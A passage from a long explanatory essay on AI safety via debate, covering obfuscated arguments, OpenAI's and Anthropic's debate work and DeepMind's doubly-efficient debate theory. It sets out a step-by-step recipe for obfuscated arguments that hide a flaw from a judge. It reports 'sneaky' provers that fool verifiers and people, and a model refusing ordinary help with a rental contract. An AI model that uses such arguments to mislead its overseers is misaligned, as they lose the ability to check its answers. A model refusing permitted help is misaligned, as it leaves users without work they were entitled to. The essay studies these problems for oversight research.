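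Cross-examination also extended the theory. In the 2018 paper's analysis, debate before a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE but nothing beyond it. The limit holds because an algorithm can find the best play by trying every possible continuation and reusing the same memory each time. This may take extremely long, but it needs only about as much memory as one transcript, which must be short enough for the judge to read.

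Suppose a computation has 2ⁿ steps and its memory contents, or "state", are too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater claims a false final state. If states were short, the honest debater could ask for the state halfway through and keep halving, as in the prime-counting example, until one wrong step remained. With large states, the dishonest debater can only describe the midpoint vaguely. In the first round, the honest debater can still ask about one well-chosen bit of the midpoint state and learn which half to attack. After another round, though, the starting point, midpoint and endpoint are all vague descriptions that fit an enormous number of states. The dishonest debater can defend either half by choosing suitable states, and no feasible number of questions will locate the error.

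Saving a copy of the model at the start changes this, because the honest debater can ask the copy for any single bit of the state at any step, such as bit 40 at step 1,000. The copy's answers can't depend on which part of the computation the debate has reached, so its usual answers amount to a fixed table of every state. The honest debater is a copy of the same model, so it can predict these answers and use them to keep halving the computation until one step remains that breaks the rules. That step involves only a few bits, so the judge can check it. If the dishonest debater gives a different value for one of these bits, the honest debater asks the saved copy for that bit several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

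The hidden table can also hold an exponentially long proof, which lets debate solve problems in NEXP. Complexity theorists had already proved a closely related result, that a checker can verify answers to problems in PSPACE by questioning one all-powerful prover, and to problems in NEXP by questioning two who can't communicate.

These results assume perfect play. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), which compared several training proposals in this way, counted a problem as within reach if a person could follow some strategy under which an optimal model would always answer correctly, even if the person couldn't verify the answer. One reader objected that no one can build a machine that plays such hard games optimally, so arguments about optimal models do not show that a real trained model is safe. Irving and colleagues had acknowledged this assumption in 2018, and the Reflection-Humans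 team hoped that it would do little harm in practice, because a trained model might have shortcuts for understanding huge arguments and could unpack just the relevant part for the judge.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about two water pipes. She was sure that, without friction, both pipes would squirt water equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, seemed to imply that one would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she knew the Bernoulli argument was wrong somewhere, but she couldn't say where. The rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw.

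The judge would have to weigh two whole arguments against each other to prefer the perpetual motion argument for being simpler, and debate was supposed to make that unnecessary.

In early 2020 the team called this the "long computation problem" and listed it as the next thing to work on. They were still optimistic that August, when Barnes invited outsiders to play the dishonest side in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. She wrote that a practised honest debater who understood the answer ought to win. The team offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, and judges had five minutes to assess the final round. To find careful judges who did not know physics, the team used a screening test on which candidates had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The December write-up does not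 report how the outsiders did. By then the problem had been renamed "obfuscated arguments", and Barnes and Christiano no longer expected a rule change to solve it.

### RSA-2048

They illustrated the problem with a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. It does, because this 617-digit number was made by multiplying two very large primes, which its creators kept secret. A computer can confirm this quickly with a primality test, which can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Nobody knew a feasible way to find the factors.

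The honest debater reports that a primality test T says the number is not prime, and supports this with two claims:

1. Lemma L is true.
2. Lemma L implies that T is always right when it says that a number is not prime.

The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, picks a number X, and also makes two claims:

1. There is no prime factor smaller than X.
2. There is no prime factor larger than X.

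The honest debater knows that at least one of the dishonest debater's claims is false. But the dishonest debater has chosen X so that, as far as either of them can tell, a factor is equally likely to be on either side, so the honest debater can only guess which claim to attack. If it could reliably pick a false claim, it could factor the number. The smaller of the two primes is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so repeatedly halving the range and correctly identifying the half that contains the prime would locate it in about a thousand steps.

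In the 2018 example about counting primes below 16, the opponent could see which range had the wrong count and follow the error down to a single number. Here the opponent has to guess at every split. With one false branch at each of about a thousand splits, it will almost certainly end up at a small range that contains no factor. The judge checks that range, finds that the dishonest debater was right about it, and rules in their favour.

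The honest debater gains nothing by saying "one of your claims must be wrong, but I don't know which", because the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof for T. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) restates the example with the range cut into many intervals. The dishonest debater claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the opponent has to check every interval to be sure of finding a false one.

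Barnes and Christiano did not think RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate. Proofs about primality tests are fairly short, and people know that factoring is hard. An honest debater could therefore persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be easy to find, so the opponent's failure to find one is evidence that the proof is correct, while failure to find a factor is very little evidence that the number is prime. They were worried about arguments where the difference between flaws that are easy to find and flaws that are hard to find is less obvious.

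### How to build one

Their recipe for an obfuscated argument works for any answer, true or false:

1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would really help your case if everyone accepted it.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
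4. Do the same for each of these two new claims, and keep going.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. Let F be the false statement you want to defend, and let A be any statement with a 50% chance of being true. You claim "A" and "A implies F". If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Exactly one claim is therefore false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

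You then pick another uncertain statement, B, and replace "A" with "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". You split "A implies F" in the same way with a statement C. This gives four claims, exactly one of which is false. Each further round doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. Ten rounds in total produce 1,024 claims, and twenty produce more than a million.

If an argument has N steps and one flaw, checking c steps at random finds the flaw with probability c/N. If a share s of the steps is flawed, the probability of finding at least one flawed step is roughly 1 − (1 − s)ᶜ.

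| Steps in the argument | Flawed steps | Steps checked | Chance of finding a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 10 | 62.5% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 10 | about 1% |
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 10 | about 0.001% |
| 1,024 | 102 | 10 | about 65% |

Random checks work on short arguments and on long ones with many mistakes, even if no one knows where the flaws are. They also work on robust arguments, whose conclusions fail only when many steps are wrong. But a recursive debate checks just one step at the end of its path, so if an argument has 1,024 steps and one flaw, an honest debater who has to guess will find it about one time in a thousand.

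Judges' mistakes make it hard to train on the small difference between a debater who loses one debate in a thousand and one who never loses. Suppose a judge gets 1% of final steps wrong in either direction. Someone defending a sound argument then wins 99.0% of debates, and someone defending the obfuscated one wins 98.9%. Detecting that difference with any confidence would take tens of thousands of debates of each kind, and a longer argument would make it smaller still. Recursion payments don't help either, because they reward debaters for knowing where the flaw is. An honest debater who has to guess keeps paying without finding anything, just like a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument.

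### What the judge sees

The difficulty would be manageable if obfuscated arguments looked suspicious. The judge's view in the two cases is as follows:

| | Sound argument for a true answer | Obfuscated argument for a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The debater making the argument | Says that the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it | Says the same |
| The opponent | Says that there is a flaw somewhere but can't say where | Says the same |
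| Who is honest | The debater making the argument | The opponent |
| Any one step that the judge checks | Always correct | Almost always correct |

If a judge ruled against every argument with many steps that all have to hold, honest arguments could lose too. Barnes and Christiano drew partial diagrams of honest arguments for two of their physics puzzles, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The two sides' answers to the final questions were also very close. The largest gap was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a physics claim, which is difficult for someone selected for not knowing physics.

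For a similar reason, a judge can't reliably identify a dishonest debater by checking whether the argument reflects how anyone would really reach the conclusion. Experts rely on intuitions and shortcuts, so when they have to justify an answer to a lay judge step by step, the justification may bear little resemblance to how they reached it.

One reader suggested that the honest debater start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would work. An expert who has solved many physics problems might suspect an argument because they know its approach tends to make things messy, but they can't prove this to the judge in a few steps. In the Filan interview, she said she might notice a fishy argument in mechanics, where energy arguments are usually simpler than arguments about forces, but in quantum physics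 she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

### How much they had shown

Irving and others had known for years that debate could fail when the best play was too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano then found that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this situation on purpose, without using cryptography or anything else the judge could learn to distrust. As far as they could tell, debaters could do this for every physics question in the study, and Barnes and Christiano had no rule that would prevent it.

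This result is narrower than a finding that debate does not work. Barnes told Filan that she and her colleagues "haven't robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy succeeds. They had written and reviewed a number of these arguments and judged that someone could become good at making them with practice, but she didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments, and they published no figures on how often obfuscated arguments fooled judges. It was unclear how much the tactic added in free-text debates, because a dishonest debater could already get by with evasion and vagueness. Nobody had tested whether a model trained by self-play would learn to argue this way. Barnes raised the possibility that models might be able to use the strategy even though people are not naturally very good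 at it.

I still put some weight on their pessimism, because they had spent more than a year trying to make debate work and had found fixes for earlier problems.

### What Barnes and Christiano concluded

Debate was meant to draw out anything a model knows. It was supposed to reward a model for giving the right answer whenever the model could find that answer efficiently, even if a full explanation in terms people understand would be impossibly long. Barnes and Christiano now called this hope "overly optimistic". They thought that if debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough power to verify.

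If the debaters run in polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for problems in the complexity class MA, where someone has to supply a complete proof short enough to check. MA is far below PSPACE or NEXP. Another reader proposed that each debater first write out a full argument in language the judge understands, and that the two then debate by quoting from each other's text. Barnes replied that this works, and that she expected debate to look much like it in practice. But, like MA, it covers only questions where the full argument is short enough to write down.

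Debate could still be useful within that limit. If a model can write out an argument that a person is unable to read, the debaters could lead the person to the one step that matters. But this helps less than it seems to, because with enough computing power to check every step, a model trained to imitate a human checker can read the debaters' full proofs without any debate.

The limit matters because much of what experts know does not come from explicit arguments. A physicist may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable amount of time, an argument that would make a layperson equally sure. Similarly, a language model picks up habits from its training text because they worked on earlier examples. To defend one of these habits in a debate, it could argue that the habit worked on each half of its training data and invite its opponent to attack either claim. But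 neither debater has a record of how well the habit worked on each example, so neither could identify which half to attack.

Amplification has the same problem, because it also relies on splitting hard questions into easier ones. In amplification, an obfuscated argument corresponds to a split that includes subquestions the model can't answer. Barnes explained that people can't always tell a bad split, which leads to a wrong answer, from a good one without working through the entire tree of subquestions. OpenAI's researchers therefore couldn't avoid the problem by returning to amplification, which debate had grown out of.

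Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward, one of which was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws. Theorists continued to look for protocols that work for debaters of limited power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed one meant specifically to deal with obfuscated arguments.

The other was to find a reason to trust what models learn from data without checking it again in every debate. Christiano had been developing an idea for this called "learning the prior", later also called "imitative generalization". Barnes explained it to Filan with photos of dogs. If all the huskies in a model's training photos are standing in snow, the model may learn that a white background means "husky" and then fail to recognise one on grass. In Christiano's scheme, the computer instead searches for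 a written guide to dog breeds. A guide scores well if people who use it label the training photos correctly and find its advice plausible before seeing any photos. "Huskies are fluffy and look like wolves" passes both tests, while "huskies are pictures with snow in them" passes only the first. People then use the best guide to label new photos, and a model learns to imitate them.

For harder subjects the guide would be far too long for anyone to read, so people would need debate or amplification to assess it, making debate one component of a larger method. Barnes said that nobody had a practical version. The guide would have to be about as easy for a computer to improve as a neural network, and people would still have to be able to understand it. Barnes and Christiano thought that machine learning experiments or theory were more likely to lead to progress on this than further experiments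 with people.

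## How OpenAI's debate team dispersed and what OpenAI did next

Two of the four main researchers on OpenAI's human debates had left the company by the spring of 2021. Irving was at DeepMind, and Christiano was starting his own research organisation. Barnes was still at OpenAI but had moved from debate to other safety work. The fourth, Long Ouyang, also stayed and became the first author of OpenAI's best-known paper on RLHF.

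### The order of events

In his slides *Safety at OpenAI*, dated 24 April 2019, Irving presented his Reflection group as one of four safety subteams. He moved to DeepMind sometime between the second half of 2019, when the human debates started, and January 2021. His *Why I joined AISI* lists both jobs but gives no reason for the move.

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research and a co-author of the original debate paper, was leaving to start a new project with a few colleagues. Amodei had told staff earlier that month. The announcement gave no reason. NDTV later attributed the departure to differences over vision and approach, an explanation too general to link it to any one research method. The project became Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

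Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. In April, he said in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) that he was working full time on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that at first consisted only of him. A few days later, in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, he wrote that he mainly wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and that he would probably have gone sooner if Irving's departure hadn't left him managing the alignment team. He also said that the timing was not a complete coincidence, since many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had left and he had less to gain by staying.

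Jan Leike, who had come from DeepMind, was running the alignment team by then. Barnes later joined ARC and built a group there that tested what AI models could do. In 2023 the group became METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | Irving is still at OpenAI |
| Second half of 2019 | The human debates begin |
| Early 2020 | *Writeup* appears, fairly hopeful, with the "long computation problem" next on the team's list |
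| By January 2021 | Irving has moved to DeepMind |
| December 2020 | *Debate update* appears; Amodei tells staff that he is leaving |
| End of January 2021 | Christiano leaves |
| April 2021 | Barnes is at OpenAI but no longer works on debate; Christiano announces ARC; Leike runs the alignment team |
| 2022 | Barnes leads evaluation work at ARC |
| 2023 | The evaluation group becomes METR |

The team had known about the problem since early 2020 and published its more pessimistic assessment of debate before Christiano left, so his and Amodei's departures can't explain the pessimism. Barnes stayed at OpenAI but stopped working on debate. She told Filan that they were "sufficiently convinced that this is a limitation" to move on, though she would have liked someone to test it properly.

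Barnes also told Filan that she mostly didn't expect anyone to train AI systems with debate, and she thought Christiano agreed. She expected the eventual method to look more like amplification. She thought debate was worth studying because it had much the same weaknesses as amplification and was far easier to try out with people. A debate needs two debaters and a judge, whereas acting out an amplification tree with 30 subquestions takes 30 people who must not know what the others are doing.

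Barnes thought Irving was more inclined to believe that developers would use something like debate itself. After he left, the people running OpenAI's debate experiments saw them largely as an easy way to learn about amplification. This probably mattered more to debate's future at OpenAI than the later departures did. Even if the experiments had gone well, Barnes and Christiano might have applied the lessons to amplification.

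Irving, meanwhile, kept working towards debate at DeepMind. In a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said he hadn't fully understood obfuscated arguments until a couple of years earlier. He may have stayed more hopeful than his former colleagues partly because he had not yet fully understood the objection that stopped them.

### Does good behaviour scale?

Irving also told 80,000 Hours about a disagreement with Amodei that they had sketched on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. As Irving remembers it, Amodei thought developers could train a model on plenty of good behaviour, make it larger, and expect the good behaviour to carry over. Irving expected something to change as models went from human ability to well beyond it. He thought nobody could be sure how a model would behave after that change, because all its training data would come from before it.

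If Amodei was right, people need to supervise only the tasks they can check, and a stronger model will apply what it has learned to the rest. Debate might still help, but developers could do without it. If Irving was right, developers need a training signal that stays accurate on tasks nobody can check, which debate is supposed to provide. But debate also relies on training carrying over to new situations. A learned model of the judge has to stay accurate as the arguments get better, and the debater has to keep answering honestly after training, when it has no opponent.

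This account relies on Irving's memory of a conversation about seven years earlier, and he is the only source for Amodei's side. But Irving's slides from April 2019 fit his account of his own view. They describe his black-swan problem, in which a weak opponent's failure to find a counterexample proves little. He didn't think making the two debaters equally strong through self-play was enough.

Irving listed several possible remedies, ending with "Something else?" Developers could train on easy questions with known answers and rely on the model to generalise to hard ones, which he called "sketchy". A model could also search for a counterexample for n steps and then for 2n steps, and learn to predict the longer search's result from the shorter one's. He thought this would work only at the margin, because it gives little information about a flaw that would take a million times longer to find.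 The debaters could argue about whether a counterexample would be findable at all, but the answer depends on how capable they are.

The slides also suggested combining debate with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Suppose Bob says that Alice is recommending a plan only because she wants power. The judge can't check this from the transcript. But if Bob could point to the part of Alice's network where the thought occurs, and the judge could inspect it, Bob would win. Irving said the details were unclear.

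Irving's evidence from practice is mostly anecdotal. In about 2022 his team at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and it did this fairly well. After they trained it on some poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was weak by later standards and that a better model would surely apply the same rule to poetry. Irving replied that Claude Fable had recently treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack and refused to help.

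Sparrow is the better example, because the model behaved well in one setting and badly in another. Refusing to discuss a rental contract is a different kind of mistake, possibly caused by an overcautious safety filter. Neither case is much evidence about models far more capable than people, which is where Irving and Amodei disagreed.

### What OpenAI pursued instead

Christiano wrote in *AMA* that he had stayed at OpenAI so long largely to help set up a team that applied the best available methods to the most advanced models. He thought such teams would also be needed to adopt any big new idea. The method OpenAI's team had ready was RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI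 had already made the new models the default for its paying developers. One of the main researchers on the human debates had thus helped bring RLHF, rather than debate, into production within about two years.

RLHF needed people only to compare answers, but OpenAI still wanted a method for training models on answers that people couldn't judge. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) mentioned debate and amplification but described recursive reward modelling as OpenAI's main direction. Leike and colleagues had proposed this method at DeepMind in 2018. Developers first train models to help people evaluate answers. People then use that help to reward a more capable model, which can in turn help with harder evaluations. Unlike in debate, the assisting model doesn't need an opponent.

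Leike's arrival may well have determined this choice. But Barnes and Christiano hadn't been pushing for debate as a training method either, so it isn't clear that OpenAI would have chosen differently under Christiano.

#### Models that criticise answers

The first substantial experiment was *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, including Ouyang and Leike. They asked people to write criticisms of short summaries and trained language models to write similar ones. Other people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had the models' criticisms to help them. The criticisms also helped with summaries that people had written to mislead.

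Irving would have considered this related to debate. Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, asked him that July what had happened to debate, and he said that in the most general sense it was "just the idea of having models that are critiquing themselves". But Saunders and colleagues left out the debate game. The critic wrote one criticism, nobody replied to it, and the critic learned by imitating people, with no reward for winning. This training gave it less incentive than a debater would have to invent a persuasive flaw, but if it did invent one, there was no second model to point that out.

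The team also compared how well a model could recognise a bad answer with how well it could explain what was wrong. Even large models seemed to recognise flaws that they could not, or did not, explain. Barnes had had the same problem with the Bernoulli argument about the water pipes. A judge who hears only the model's explanations gets no help with the flaws they leave out.

#### The Superalignment team

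In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The team's main experimental paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), took up the question that Irving and Amodei had argued about. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a small model as a stand-in for human supervisors and a large one as a stand-in for a superhuman AI system. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and then trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. If the large model had only copied its supervisor, it would have done no better than the small model.

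They measured the result as the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

(s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak supervisor's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy when trained on the supervisor's labels, and c is its accuracy when trained on correct labels. If w is 60%, s is 70% and c is 80%, the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels has recovered half the gap between w and c.

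On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. It came close to GPT-3.5's performance when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the weaker model's labels. It recovered much less of the gap at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does in RLHF.

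This gives Amodei's view some support, since a strong model can do better than a supervisor that makes mistakes. But people could answer all of these questions, and GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of human writing about similar ones. Burns and colleagues warned that superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. Unlike a debate judge, who hears arguments and may reach a better verdict, the weak supervisor gets no help, and the developers hope that the strong model will work out what the supervisor meant.

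Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had lasted less than a year. Leike joined Anthropic the same month. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time (Nolan, 2025), and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). His stated complaint was about the company's priorities as a whole, and debate had not been his team's main direction. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI were left.

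#### CriticGPT and prover-verifier games

Two more papers co-authored by Leike appeared that summer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looks for mistakes in code. Reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of paid human experts in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT was rewarded for useful criticism and had no opponent to challenge the bugs it sometimes made up.

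*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, came closer to debate because it used a dishonest player. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school maths problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds, with the right answers supplied, and repeated the process.

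Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with little time got better at judging the helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgments. But the sneaky solutions became harder for them to judge, so some of what a model learns about fooling a small verifier can also fool people.

The two provers never answered each other. The verifier read one solution at a time, and nobody pointed out the flaw in a sneaky one. The method also needed problems with known answers, both to reward the provers and to train the verifier. It usefully taught models to write solutions that are easy to check, but debate was meant for questions the developers can't answer themselves.

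OpenAI has no known paper from 2025 or 2026 on training models through debate. It could be doing such work privately, but its published research had moved away from debate well before Leike left.

### Debate at Anthropic

As Irving remembers it, Anthropic's chief executive was the person least likely to think that debate was necessary. Yet Anthropic later trained language models to debate, which OpenAI hadn't done. Its researchers worked with a group at New York University and reported the results in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The acknowledgements include Irving, Askell and Leike, who by then worked at three different companies.

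The experiments followed a draft agenda by Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham. Two copies of a model each argue for one of two possible answers to a question, and the judge reads the whole exchange. OpenAI's human debates had used increasingly elaborate rules to narrow the argument to a single point. Bowman and Lanham dropped these rules and expected the debaters and the judge to learn useful habits through training. They hoped this would be less brittle, but they accepted that some questions would take an enormous amount of work to settle or could not be settled.

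They also planned to train the judge on questions whose answers the experimenters knew. Their response to obfuscated arguments was to let the judge leave a debate undecided if neither side made a complete case, so a judge who couldn't follow a long argument wouldn't have to accept it. This limits the harm these arguments do but doesn't help the honest debater win. A true answer that needs a long argument could also end up undecided, and the model would then learn nothing from that question. Bowman and Lanham aimed only for a judge who could learn whatever the debater "could fully justify", which is close to the limit that Barnes and Christiano had described.

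#### A debate without replies

The Anthropic team used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge couldn't. Debaters could quote as much as they liked, and a program marked each quotation as verified only if it matched the text. The amount they quoted stayed about the same during training, so they weren't winning by quoting more of the passage.

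Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because the models didn't respond to their opponents' points and couldn't stay coherent over several rounds. So the team had each debater write a single opening statement without seeing the other's. A debater could try to anticipate objections, but it couldn't respond to its opponent's statement or point out the flaws in it.

Both debaters were the same model, a fine-tuned version of Claude 2. The judge model gave each answer a score, and debater A's reward was the difference between them:

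r_A = ℓ_A − ℓ_B

Here ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the judge's scores for the two answers, before conversion into probabilities. A's reward, ℓ_A − ℓ_B, is the natural logarithm of the odds the judge gave A's answer. It was zero if the judge gave both answers equal probability, and about 2.2 if the judge gave A's answer a 90% probability. B received the opposite reward, ℓ_B − ℓ_A. The team at first also rewarded generally well-written text, but later found this unnecessary.

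Training worked in the sense that later versions of the debater beat earlier ones. Generating several arguments and using the one the judge rated highest improved the results further. The researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers to 1,586 questions and tested it on 500 others. For comparison, they trained a "blind" judge that saw the questions and answers but no arguments.

| Training step | Judge who reads the arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
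|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The blind judge did much better than the 50% from guessing, presumably because some wrong answers look wrong even without the passage. It didn't improve with training, so the other judge must have learned something about assessing arguments. With only 500 questions, each figure is uncertain by about two points, but the widening difference between the two judges is probably real.

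The result is less informative about training the debaters. Each row averages over the same collection of weak and strong debaters, so the rise from 73.1% to 77.7% comes from training the judge on the correct answers. The team found no clear effect of debater strength on the accuracy of verdicts. Debate depends on this effect, because a judge can't be trained on correct answers to questions that nobody can answer. The update suggests that the models were not yet capable enough. That is plausible, since they couldn't manage a second round, but the experiment can't rule out a flaw in the method.

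Accuracy also fell sharply when the dishonest debater was stronger than the honest one. The trained judge performed better in this situation than the untrained judge, but clearly had room for improvement.

The update called the protocol promising "in a simple and constrained setting" and said the biggest need was for more tasks. It proposed training debaters and a judge together on several tasks with known answers, then moving to a new kind of task and training only the debaters. The experimenters would know the answers to the new task but would not train the judge on them, so any improvement in its verdicts would have to come from better arguments. The update also proposed using human judges and testing whether debate still works when the models actively try to undermine it.

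## DeepMind's theory of debaters with limited computation

Irving's Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind worked towards debate while training models in simpler ways. In a hiring post from May 2022, Irving and his colleague Rohin Shah gave debate as an example of how AI systems could help people supervise them, and described the team's recent papers as steps in that direction. They did not expect to end up with the exact game from 2018, and thought the idea should be read as "agents should critique themselves".

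*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), one of those papers, introduced GopherCite, a model that answers a question and backs up the answer with a quotation. A program checks that the quotation matches the source word for word, and people judge whether it supports the answer. DeepMind trained a reward model on these judgements and used it to pick the best of several answers, to train GopherCite further and to decide when it should decline to answer. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) introduced Sparrow, a chatbot that could search Google before replying. The interface could show people the text Sparrow had found.

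Both systems gave people evidence, as a debater would, but neither was trained to debate. A genuine quotation can mislead if the next sentence in the source contradicts it, and neither system had an opponent with a reason to quote that sentence. DeepMind's first major work on debate was theoretical.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theory assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power. In November 2023, Irving and two DeepMind colleagues, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, dropped this assumption for the honest debater in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their honest debater does little more work than it would need to solve the problem directly, and it wins even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The judge does far less work than the honest debater. "Doubly-efficient" refers to the efficiency of both the honest debater and the judge,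 and the term comes from research on checking computations that an untrusted machine has carried out.

In DeepMind's theory, a task is a list of instructions in ordinary language, some of which call for human judgement, such as deciding whether a scientific study has an obvious flaw. Theorists represent this judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no in a single step. Debaters consult the oracle by predicting what a person would say, but a real person has to answer the judge's questions, so only those count as human effort.

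Earlier theorems about checking a single powerful machine don't apply to this setting because they require a full mathematical description of every step, which nobody has for human judgement. The best-known ones are also false if the computation can consult a black box. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided both problems by making two debaters compete.

Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses. The task is to ask whether a person would accept each clause, keep a running count of the ones they would reject, and call the contract sound if the final count is zero. Alice says the contract is sound.

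1. Alice writes out the whole record, with a predicted human answer and the running count for every clause.
2. Bob names one line that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that line and the few entries it depends on, and puts at most one question to a person.
4. Bob wins if the line is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

Suppose clause 612 lets the supplier raise its prices at will, and Alice records it as acceptable. Bob names line 612, a person reads the clause and rejects it, and Alice loses. If Alice marks the clause as bad but leaves the count at zero, the judge can see the mistake without asking anyone. If Alice's record is correct, Bob loses whichever line he names, no matter how much computing power he has. A person answers one question at most, even if the contract has a million clauses.

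For a task with T steps, in which each question to a person is at most l bits long, the theorem gives these limits:

| Participant | Work needed |
|---|---|
| Each honest debater | O(T log T) steps |
| Judge | O(l log T) steps |
| People | O(1) questions |

O(…) means that a quantity grows no faster than a fixed multiple of what is in the brackets, so O(1) means that it stays below a fixed number that does not depend on T. These limits rely on a form of cross-examination and a judge who can look up single entries instead of reading the whole record. Without these, the debaters have to keep halving the computation, and the judge has to read snapshots of the computation's entire memory.

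People are needed only during training. Afterwards, the developers would still run the debate, but without people, and trust Alice's answer unless Bob objected.

If Alice has to find a solution as well as check it, she first writes down the solution and her justification, and the debate covers the checking. This version handles every problem in MA, even when the checker can also consult people. Barnes and Christiano had named MA as the limit of what debate could be trusted with when debaters have limited computing power. The theorem shows debate can reach this limit with very little human effort, but the result doesn't extend beyond it.

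### When people disagree

Two people may give different answers to the same question, so DeepMind extended the protocol to oracles that answer at random with fixed probabilities. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice has to estimate how likely a person is to find a clear flaw in a particular study. Suppose she answers 75%. She and Bob then each supply a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two and keeps only the part after the decimal point, so neither debater can rig the result alone. If they supply 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3. This is below 0.75, so the protocol records the study as flawed and the review continues. Bob can stop the debate at any step by objecting to Alice's probability. The judge then asks many people about that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

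Small errors in the probabilities can add up over a long task, so the theorem includes a stability condition that the task be K-Lipschitz. This means that changing every answer's probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. The honest debater then does O(K²T log T) work, and people answer O(K²) questions. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises this figure.

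Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 separate judgements are all "yes". If each has a 99.9% chance of being "yes", the conclusion holds about 90% of the time. If each has a 99% chance, it holds only 37% of the time. Lowering each chance by less than one percentage point lowers the result by more than 50 points, so K is at least about 60. But if the conclusion needs only a majority of 101 judgements, and each has a 90% chance of being "yes", K is about 2. Requiring every judgement to be "yes" could therefore take roughly 900 times as many human answers as requiring a majority.

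Even when K is small, the published constants are impractical. With K = 1, the judge has to check Alice's probability to within about a sixth of a percentage point, which takes about 20 million human answers. The theorem guarantees only that this number won't grow as the task gets longer. The researchers also checked a version of the theorem in Lean, with different constants.

The theory makes two other demanding assumptions. The debaters have to predict human judgements very accurately, and those judgements have to be right on the whole. Random disagreement is manageable, but if most people make the same mistake about a question, asking more people doesn't help. The theory leaves this problem open.

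### Why recursion brings obfuscated arguments back

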